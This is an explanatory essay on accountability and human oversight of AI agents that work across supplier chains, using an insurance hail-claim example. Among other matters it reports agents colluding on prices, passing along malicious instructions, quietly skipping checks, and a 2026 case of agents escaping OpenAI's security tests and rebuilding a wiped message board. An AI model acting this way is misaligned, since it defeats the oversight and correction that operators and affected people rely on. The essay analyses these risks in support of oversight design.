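| Assessment company | Stopped sending doubtful cases to a person | The compressed photographs and the agent's answer |
| Insurer | Refused every claim without visible damage | The original photographs and the final report |

Each decision might be defensible on its own. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that some risks arise from how several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only once a customer uses the combined system. Suppliers may also withhold what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons. *Position is Power* (2025) describes the same difficulty with system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give a model. A company that notices bias can't tell whether the cause is its own prompt, one that another company added earlier, or the combination.

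*No One to Blame* (2026) argues that every boundary between organizations adds gaps to the documentation and gives each party another chance to blame someone else. Agents that hire other agents make this worse. If each handover has a 90% chance of leaving a usable record, an investigator can reconstruct a chain of five handovers 59% of the time. If one agent hires two, those two each hire two, and those four each hire two, there are 14 handovers, and the chance of a complete record falls to 23%.

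Outsiders can see even less. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps relationships among about 9,700 organizations using automated searches of more than 13,000 public documents, which leave out private deals. A map like this can show a regulator which suppliers many companies depend on, but not which of them handled a particular driver's claim.

### What happened when companies subcontracted labor

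American companies have already split up work in this way among people. David Weil, who from 2014 to 2017 ran the federal agency that enforces the minimum wage, calls the result the "fissured workplace". *Preparing for the Future of Work Through Understanding the Present of Work* (Weil, 2019), his testimony to Congress, describes hotels and grocery chains that hire cleaning companies, which hire smaller companies to staff particular buildings or shifts. Every company in the chain needs a profit, so margins shrink toward the bottom. Labor is also one of the few costs that the lowest company controls, which tempts it to underpay its workers.

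A chain of AI suppliers could cut spending on checking instead of wages. Suppose an insurer pays $18 per assessment, and an orchestrator and an assessment company each keep 20% of what they receive. The subcontractor that does the work gets $11.52. If each assessment requires $7 of computing and a proper human review costs $6, the subcontractor can make a profit only by skipping some reviews.

Unclear responsibility can also make work more dangerous. In the mid-2000s, AT&T, Verizon and other companies expanded their cell networks through several layers of subcontractors. Workers on the towers, often employed at the bottom of the chain, died at three times the rate of underground coal miners. Climbing towers is dangerous whoever the employer is, so the comparison doesn't show how many deaths subcontracting caused.

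Fast food allows a better comparison, because outlets of the same brand can have different owners. *Does Ownership Structure Influence Regulatory Behavior?* (Ji and Weil, 2009) studied government investigations at the 20 largest American chains. Franchised outlets owed their workers $4,265 more in unpaid wages per investigation than comparable chain-owned outlets, a difference of about four times the average amount owed. The published version, *The Impact of Franchising on Labor Standards Compliance* (Ji and Weil, 2015), also reports far more noncompliance at franchised outlets.

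Ji and Weil's explanation is that a franchisee keeps the savings from underpaying staff, while any damage to the brand falls on the whole chain. The contracts made franchisees responsible for obeying the law, but the chains did not monitor whether they obeyed it. Inspectors had picked many outlets because they expected violations or had received complaints, so the figures may not apply to outlets they did not investigate.

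Small owners seem to be a large part of the problem, since the very largest franchisees were an exception to the pattern. Branded hotels tended to comply better than unbranded ones, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Labor Standards Compliance in Low-Wage Industries*. These results suggest that outsourcing does the most harm when the company doing the work has little reputation to lose and the company with a reputation to protect isn't responsible.

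The comparison with AI is limited because an underpaid cleaner can complain to an inspector, while an agent that skips a step has no reason to report it. With AI, the victims are also more likely to be outsiders, such as drivers whose claims were refused, who may not know that a subcontractor exists.

### An Australian framework for agents that cross company lines

In August 2026 the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for agents that deal with other companies' agents. The framework, funded by the Australian government, sorts these systems by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organization runs every agent and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organizations accept the same rules, as they might when joining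 a marketplace. In an open environment, agents deal with unfamiliar agents, and no authority covers both sides.

Many of the failures that Reid and colleagues describe are familiar from human business. Agents can bargain in bad faith, exhaust a shared resource or settle on high prices without discussing them. Organizations already limit what each employee may do, and they stop the person who requests a payment from approving it. Reid and colleagues think organizations can extend such practices to agents.

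Other failures are new because agents differ from employees. A mistake can spread through a system before anyone can step in. The same flaw can appear in thousands of copies of an agent at once. An agent may also exist for only a few minutes, so the threat of dismissal can't deter it.

For each failure, the framework lists possible controls and who could apply them. This is a selection:

| Failure | What an agent's owner can do | What the owners need to arrange together |
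|---|---|---|
| Two agents give "deadline" different meanings | Use structured messages instead of free text | Agree on definitions and a common format |
| An agent makes an unauthorized purchase | Require a person's approval for important purchases | Confirm the terms first and allow time to cancel |
| Malicious instructions spread between agents | Filter messages and limit what each agent can do | Test the whole system and tag data with its origin |
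| Sellers' agents settle on high prices | Check the agents' messages and reasoning | Monitor prices across the market |
| Many buyers' agents switch seller at once | Little | Delay transactions, and pause trading if necessary |
| Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Sign a record of what its own agents did | Share an identity system and a log that reveals tampering |

In one of the framework's invented examples, a company lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000 on servers and later cuts the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start of several days of negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Within one organization, a manager could cancel the order, but here the seller's agent has already accepted, so the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

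Even complete records of messages may not reveal that algorithms are keeping prices high. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German gas stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, even though the algorithms had no direct way to communicate. An investigator who read every message between the stations would have found no agreement to raise prices, and could have noticed the change only by comparing prices across the market.

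Open environments have the fewest controls, since nobody can make a stranger's agent identify itself. An owner with a hundred agents can have ninety-nine of them recommend the other one. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

Much of the evidence behind the framework comes from simulations and security tests. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few had deliberately connected agents even within their own organization. The framework is therefore mostly a forecast of possible failures rather than a measure of how common they are.

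### Who answers in law today

A company usually can't avoid responsibility by blaming its own software. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but another page of the website said the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but it relied on the ordinary idea that a company is responsible for what its website tells customers.

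Companies can also be bound by contracts their software makes. Nearly every American state has adopted a model law from 1999 under which two companies' programs can form a contract even if no person has seen the terms. Courts have not settled how the law applies when an agent misinterprets its instructions.

The driver with the hail damage can therefore pursue the insurer, but the insurer may struggle to recover its loss from whoever made the mistake. Cobbe and colleagues note that smaller customers of AI services usually get a standard contract, and that providers arrange their services to reduce their own legal risk. If the assessment company's contract limits its liability to its $18 fee, the insurer bears nearly all of a $4,000 loss. The insurer then has a strong reason to choose its suppliers carefully, but the assessment company has little reason to improve.

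The EU's AI Act divides duties between a provider, which develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system. For "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or pricing life and health insurance, the provider must manage risks, document the system and make sure the system can keep logs. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and assign people to oversee the system. A deployer that puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties. The provider must also have written agreements with most component suppliers that give it the information and technical access it needs.

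The EU has postponed most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on those models.

These categories don't fit a long chain very well. Assessing hail damage isn't on the high-risk list, and an orchestrator that only passes on requests may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the agent that does the work. Even for hiring, which is on the list, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) argues that the law overlooks how responsibility is split in practice. The employer may be legally required to prevent bias that only its suppliers are technically able to find.

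The EU has gone further in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes banks, insurers and other financial companies fully responsible for managing the risks of technology they buy from outside suppliers. They must keep a register of their technology contracts. If a supplier supports an important function, the contract must let the company and its supervisor inspect the supplier, and the company must have a plan for ending the arrangement.

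DORA also lets European supervisors examine suppliers directly if much of the financial sector depends on them. The first list of these "critical" suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can penalize a critical supplier that won't cooperate with an examination. They can't force it to follow their recommendations, but as a last resort national authorities can make financial companies stop using it.

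A small company that supplies assessment agents is unlikely to be on that list, so DORA would affect it mainly through its customers' contracts. Fifty insurers might each want the right to inspect a company with three employees. Rules that make outsourcing safer could therefore also push insurers toward larger suppliers.

### Building a record that crosses company lines

Researchers have proposed technical tools that would let an investigator follow a claim through all these companies. The agent first needs an identity that strangers can check. A trusted issuer would confirm that the insurer is a real company and give it a digital credential, which the insurer would use to sign credentials for its own agents. The cryptographic standards exist, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer for agents. Websites once had a similar problem, which Let's Encrypt largely solved by issuing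 free security certificates automatically.

The credential also has to show what the agent may do. An insurer might authorize its agent to order assessments at up to $40 each until the end of the month, and to give any agent it hires only part of that authority. Withdrawing authority is harder, because the insurer can't notify everyone who might check the credential. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, but even if a credential lasts only an hour, an agent could make thousands of unauthorized purchases before it expires.

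Before committing to a deal, the two agents would each restate the terms so that software, or a person for large deals, could compare them. Each company would then sign a record of what its agents received, did and sent, filed under a shared claim number. An investigator could join these records and see that the hail photographs left the insurer at full size and reached the assessor compressed. The signatures would stop a company from later denying that it made a record, even if the record was false. Separate companies could then share some of the accountability assets that Hydari and Muzaffar expect a single organization to hold.

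Companies may hesitate to share records that contain secrets. Cryptography can help, for example by letting a buyer prove that it has enough money without revealing its bank balance. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for a British government research program, proposes tools that would manage such exchanges for people who know nothing about cryptography. The tools would turn a user's loosely stated wishes into a precise security policy, negotiate a common policy with the other side, work out how to enforce it, and give the user a verifiable report. A lender could, for instance, prove that it had deleted an applicant's financial history.

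Much of this is still research. According to the plan, the most advanced cryptography isn't practical for many uses yet, and secure hardware, which is practical, offers weaker guarantees. ARIA has nearly £50 million for the program and will test the tools in an "Arena", where agents will run businesses in a small economy and sell real products.

Records deter cheating only if suppliers lose something when they are caught. A customer can't punish an agent that no longer exists, but it can ask the agent's owner for a bond, money that a third party holds and pays out if the owner breaks the agreement. Suppose a supplier saves $31 by skipping a proper inspection. If customers catch 1% of skipped inspections, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed $3,100 to make cheating unprofitable. Courts often refuse to enforce contractual penalties far above the actual loss, but if shared records raise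 the detection rate to 20%, a penalty of just over $155 is enough.

A supplier that can't afford to tie up money in a bond could buy insurance instead, at a price that depends on how careful it is. But insurance reduces what a supplier loses by being careless, so the supplier should probably pay part of each loss itself.

Bonds and audit trails are used after something has gone wrong. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that agents can act so quickly that safeguards have to be in place beforehand. They are particularly concerned with permeability, their term for how easily a crisis in agent markets could spread to the human economy. One of their ideas is that a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, might contain a crash. They accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents need to buy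 real goods and services. Permeability depends on many companies' choices, so no single company can set it.

### When an orchestrator becomes the overseer

Most of these mechanisms need an organization to run them, one that can issue identities, define message formats, monitor prices and pause trading. Orchestrators and payment networks are obvious candidates because they already sit between buyers and sellers and hold much of the data.

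Payment networks have begun to take on part of this role. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks involved see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase, according to Reid and colleagues. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. Card networks already act somewhat like private regulators. Their rules determine who bears the loss when a customer disputes a charge, and merchants with too many disputes can lose the ability to accept cards. Similar rules for agents could give buyers a remedy without going to court.

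This could make a public regulator's job easier too. Examiners could start with the orchestrator that sends 400 small assessment companies most of their work, rather than with the companies themselves. DORA's direct examination of critical suppliers is a precedent, although it covers only suppliers to financial firms.

But an orchestrator could also gain control over work that it doesn't own. It might change how all 400 companies assess hail damage by adjusting its ranking formula or the information it requires. Those companies would still be small and separately owned, so statistics on firm size and vertical integration would show dispersal even though, in practice, one company was making many of the decisions.

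Weil describes something similar at Uber and other platforms, where software sets prices, monitors workers and in many ways manages them, although they are legally independent contractors. More generally, he found that lead companies specify their suppliers' work in great detail but often have little legal responsibility for how the suppliers treat their workers.

ARIA warns about platforms that control identity, rules and fees and can see everything that passes through them. It wants agents to find and verify each other directly, using shared security protocols. But only someone who can compare prices across the market can detect collusion like that among German gas stations. If agents deal privately, nobody may be able to do this. As a compromise, companies could send limited price data to an independent monitor, such as a public authority, that is neither a trader nor a platform.

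An orchestrator's interests may also conflict with its role as an overseer. If a careless assessor handles 100,000 claims a year at $18 each and the orchestrator earns 20% of each fee, suspending that assessor could cost the orchestrator $360,000 a year, unless other assessors can take the work. The orchestrator may be too lenient with its busiest suppliers and too strict with any that compete with its own services. Suppliers would have more protection if they could appeal a suspension and take their ratings to another orchestrator.

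Legislators could also make orchestrators responsible for what they control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In the hail case, the orchestrator would bear some of the responsibility for compressing the photographs, and more if its logs recorded a sharp rise in refusals afterward. This rule would give orchestrators a reason to study their logs, but it could tempt them to keep fewer, so the law would have to specify which logs they must keep.

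## Where people can still review and stop agents

To prevent harm rather than trace it afterward, a person has to notice the problem in time and have the power to stop it. Both become harder when agents act thousands of times a day, whether they belong to one company or hundreds.

### Five points at which a person can intervene

The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different jobs. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a person may approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch the agent work or inspect the result, and each job gives them different information. Someone who approves a general plan can't catch a wrong figure in one of its steps. If the agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person finds out too late to stop it.

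An insurer that uses agents to handle claims could put a person at five points:

| Where the person steps in | What the person sees | Time to act | What the person can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | One step, such as a damage estimate, and the evidence for it | Seconds or minutes, while the agent waits | Everything if the agent waits, but little once a letter has gone out |
| Each contract or payment | The supplier, price and terms | Minutes to days, until the other side accepts or the bank pays | Everything before then, but afterward only what the contract, the other side or a court allows |
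| The budget | Total spending by each agent or supplier | Days or weeks, though software can enforce a cap at once | Future spending only |
| The written policy | The rules and summary results, such as the share of claims refused | Weeks | Future decisions, and past ones if the insurer reopens them |
| The decision to deploy | Test results and suppliers' documents | Weeks or months before launch | The whole plan before launch, but afterward only further use |

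An insurer that runs all its own agents can put people at all five points, although if it rents a model, the developer may still decide when to replace it. An insurer that buys assessments from another company controls the contract, the payment and its own budget. The supplier controls each action and much of the policy, and may start using a new agent without telling the insurer. But buying also adds a checkpoint, because the insurer can withhold payment for a suspicious batch of assessments. Work that passes between its own departments may involve no payment.

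Stopping an agent also requires another way to get the work done. If the insurer has dismissed its human assessors, switching off its agents leaves drivers waiting for their claims to be paid. A second supplier could take over if it doesn't use the same faulty model.

### Reading 20,000 actions a day

Suppose agents take 20,000 consequential actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each action can handle 160 in an eight-hour day, so reviewing everything takes 125 people. Reviewing a random sample of 2%, or 400 actions, takes 2.5 people. Even if they never make a mistake, they would catch an average of 0.4 harmful actions a day, or one every two and a half days, while 49 others went through unreviewed.

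If 200 firms share the same work equally, the total reading time doesn't change. Each firm handles 100 actions a day, and its 2% sample takes six minutes to read. That sample will include a harmful action about once every 500 days, but each firm still needs somebody who can recognize one. If each reviewer needs 40 hours a year to maintain that skill, the total is 120 hours for three reviewers at a single large firm and 8,000 hours for 200 firms with one reviewer each.

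Some problems show up only in the totals. If each action is a decision on a claim and agents normally refuse 5% of claims, a fault in a shared model might add 20 wrongful refusals a day at the large firm. After 20 days, that firm would have 400 more refusals than expected, nearly three times the standard deviation, a measure of ordinary random variation. A firm with 100 claims a day, and the same share wrongly refused, would need about 4,000 days, or 11 years, to see an equally clear signal.

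A fault confined to one firm is easier to notice if the firm is small. If all 20 wrongful refusals happen at one small firm, its refusals rise from about 5 a day to 25, and somebody there should notice the same week. Small firms are therefore most likely to miss faults they share with others. They could pool their figures or hire a common reviewer, but that reviewer would need access to all their records.

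Choosing which actions to review can matter more than reviewing more of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. At 20,000 actions a day, the first would need 49 reviewers and the second 37. One plausible reason is that the second system gave better warning of its mistakes.

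Irreversible actions are another priority for review, and they may be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 20,000 actions would include 160 irreversible ones, which one reviewer could read in a day. But Claude classified the actions from limited information, and nearly half were in software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version. The share is probably higher in a business that mostly sends payments and letters.

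### How well people catch agents' mistakes

These calculations assume that a reviewer who reads a harmful action will recognize it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people, who each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the checks did not catch. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

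Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect and rated their confidence, they were confident or very confident. People who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it spent 5.8 minutes, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

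A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Participants' catch rate also rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after they saw the results of their earlier work. Practice may explain some of this improvement, but the increase suggests that reviewers benefit from learning what they missed.

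If claims reviewers also recognized about 39% of the harmful actions they read, those checking the 2% sample would catch one roughly every six days. All 125 reviewers together would catch about 8 of the 20 each day. Insurance claims aren't Python programs, so the share recognized could be higher or lower. It might well be lower, because people find it hard to stay alert for something they almost never see. A third of the tasks in the experiment contained a silent defect, while only one action in a thousand is harmful in the example.

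Better displays may not make people more accurate when they review an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check the steps taken by an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors in the usual long list of steps. A new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

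Experienced users mostly don't watch agents work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the task with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely monitored the agent live. Several treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. When an agent fixed one problem, the developers had to review everything again because it might have changed something else.

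Many developers don't want more interruptions. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a system for supervising coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users, and 11 preferred check-ins at important milestones. Yet the most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review.

### Review that exists only on paper

A company can have a reviewer approve every action and still have little control over its agents. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "fictional human oversight", where the reviewer is formally in charge but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to make an independent judgment. Their paper offers a perspective on the problem but no data on how common it is.

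A high approval rate doesn't show whether people are reviewing an agent's requests carefully. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic says that people stop paying close attention after approving so many. But if 93% of the requests were sensible, careful users would approve about as many. Similarly, Kasneci and Kasneci point out that when reviewers leave work unchanged, the system could be good or the review could be a formality.

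They suggest measuring how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they override the system or refer a case upward, and how many planted errors they find. Planted errors are the most informative because the company knows the right answer. The large firm in the example reads 2,000 actions in a five-day week, so it could plant 50 wrong decisions and see how many its reviewers catch. A small firm that reads ten actions a week and plants one error each week would need almost a year to run the same test. Small firms would probably have to share test cases or buy them from a specialist.

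*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing agents also makes people worse at it over time. The paper builds on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. The paper adds that developers may use approvals to train agents, so if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training could teach agents to sound confident.

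This position paper reviews earlier research and involved no new participants. Much of its evidence on declining skills comes from people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and a full-time reviewer might be affected differently. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, often in long sequences that are much harder to follow.

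The proposed remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's. Reviewers also shouldn't benefit from approving the work. Rotation is easier for a large firm with 125 reviewers than for a small firm with one, but the small firm's reviewer may keep the skill by still handling some claims personally.

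Companies may not know which agents they have. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners at companies expanding their use of agents. Some companies had thousands of agents, many built by employees who weren't programmers. An agent often has the same access as the employee who made it, so someone without permission to see patients' records could get them by asking an agent made by a colleague who has permission. Practitioners also feared agents that kept giving themselves new tasks, with no clear owner to stop them.

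Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for managing such risks. Their survey of 370 executives found that 80.2% considered automatic blocks on policy violations critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, the paper reports only the share who chose the highest rating, 40%, so the figures don't show that executives prefer automatic blocks to human oversight. The interviews and survey are evidence of what companies worry about, but they don't measure how often those problems happen.

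### The EU's human oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and decide when not to use it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that they should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must also be able to override or reverse the output and stop the system in a "safe state". For certain systems that identify people from their physical features, two qualified people must confirm each identification before anyone acts on it.

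Like the Act's other high-risk duties, this one won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Many agents will never fall under it, because most of the Act's requirements depend on what a system is for.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the oversight duty is weakest for the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent. The provider has to build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must assign competent overseers, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that its general duty to follow the provider's instructions requires it to set up a complicated review process. An employer could buy a hiring agent with an excellent review screen but give its one trained reviewer 2,000 applications a day, too many to check carefully.

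They also doubt that a stop button or a rollback will work well for agents. An automatic shutdown needs someone to foresee what should trigger it, and a rollback needs an earlier safe state to return to. If an agent has rejected an applicant and another person has taken the job, restoring yesterday's database won't undo the harm. A person can press a stop button without having foreseen the problem, but someone has to notice it in time. When work involves more than one company, the button may stop the employer's agent while a supplier's agent continues with tasks it has already accepted.

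The critique is a legal analysis written before these rules take effect, so it can't show how courts or regulators will interpret them. Courts and regulators could read "effectively overseen" strictly and ask for evidence that reviewers have enough time and catch planted errors, which would make it harder to pass off fictional oversight as compliance.

### Moving control up to rules and limits

Long before AI, large organizations operated without managers reviewing every decision. A bank's managers set lending limits, require a second signature on big loans and inspect a sample of the rest. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people can oversee agents in a similar way. Before an agent starts, its principal writes down rules, values and limits, and specifies when the agent must hand a case to a person. Afterward, the principal inspects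 what happened and revises the rules.

Suppose a hard limit on payments blocks 8 of the 20 harmful actions in the example. Another rule sends 300 unusual cases a day to reviewers, including 6 of the harmful ones, and reviewers recognize half of those. The firm also keeps its random sample of 400, which will catch almost none of the other 6. Together, the rules and reviewers stop about 11 harmful actions a day, and the firm needs between four and five people for the reviews. If 125 people read everything and also recognized half of the harmful actions, they would catch 10.

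The result depends entirely on foreseeing the harm. If no rule anticipates any of the 20 harmful actions, the 400 random checks will catch one every five days on average. A rule can also cause the harm. If the insurer tells its agents to refuse every claim without visible damage, the wrongful refusals will comply with the policy, and a reviewer who checks only whether agents followed it will approve them.

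The people affected can sometimes spot these errors sooner than reviewers. If 20 drivers a day are wrongly refused and 5% complain, the insurer will receive one complaint a day, which is more cases than even perfect reviewers would find in the random sample. But complaints help only if they reach someone who can change the faulty rule. When the insurer buys its assessments from a supplier, complaints go to the insurer even though the rule may belong to the supplier.

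Baum and colleagues accept that the comparison with human staff is imperfect. Employees learn an organization's aims through training and conversation, and a manager can ask whether they understand why a rule matters. With an agent, the principal has to spell out much more of this in advance. Their account is philosophical, and they don't test it on working agents.

Anthropic's usage data offer some support for giving agents more freedom while keeping a way to intervene. New users of its coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns (the work it does between a user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to intervening when necessary. The agent also stopped to ask questions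 more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

This shows that some users still intervene after they stop approving each action, but it doesn't show that they intervene in the cases that matter. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may not ask its questions at the right moments. The interviews with developers suggest that few people watch closely in between.

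Rules therefore seem a good replacement for step-by-step approval when the company can describe the harm in advance and people still check the few irreversible actions. Relying on rules also makes mistakes in them more harmful. At one large firm, a bad rule can affect 20,000 decisions a day. If 200 firms split those decisions evenly, a bad rule at one of them affects 100 a day, unless all the firms copied it from the same orchestrator.

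### Recording who could have said no

Once a company relies on rules, it needs to know who can change them or stop the agents that follow them. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. The paper is mainly about AI developers, but it proposes that banks, hospitals, insurers and other users record who acted on a model's output, who could have overruled it and what happened.

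Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register of agents, because putting a person's name on each of 20,000 actions a day would give an investigator very little information. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate system would log what the agent did, because an agent that writes its own log could falsify it.

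An expiry date would stop agents whose owners have left the company or forgotten about them. Renewals seem manageable, since an insurer with 400 agents and a 90-day limit would have about 1,600 a year, or six each working day. But an owner could renew an agent without reviewing it, so the insurer would need to check some of the renewals.

Recording who can overrule a decision would be useful before anything goes wrong. An insurer that runs its own assessment agent might name its head of claims, who can halt a payment or reopen a case. An insurer that buys assessments might have to record that nobody on its staff can change an estimate and that its purchasing manager can only end the contract. It could then negotiate for the right to suspend the supplier's agent, or keep the final decision on large claims for its own staff.

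Rosenbacke and colleagues also want evidence that a stop works. They say a company should show that someone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation, or else disclose that nobody has. A test can reveal that the person on duty lacks the password, or that the agent's subcontractors keep working after the agent is stopped. The number of stops is a poor measure of control, since frequent stops may mean that earlier checks are failing. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative.

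The agents that broke out of OpenAI's security tests in 2026 show why the power to stop agents isn't enough. OpenAI owned the agents and the test environment, so no contract prevented it from stopping them. Engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May, but OpenAI did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After the company wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

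The record can also become a formality. If staff log an objection only after the decision, the record shows that somebody disagreed but not that the objection could have changed anything. Naming a person makes little difference if nothing happens when that person ignores a warning. A company may also name a junior employee who can't really refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require the named person to be senior, keep challengers' names out of the public summary, and judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time instead of whether it turned out well.

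They base the proposal on older practices, such as the cord any Toyota production worker can pull to stop the line. They acknowledge that neither these precedents nor theories of governance prove the measures will work for AI. A company could test the register by picking an agent at random, asking its named owner without warning to stop it, and timing how long it takes for all its actions to stop, including those at suppliers.
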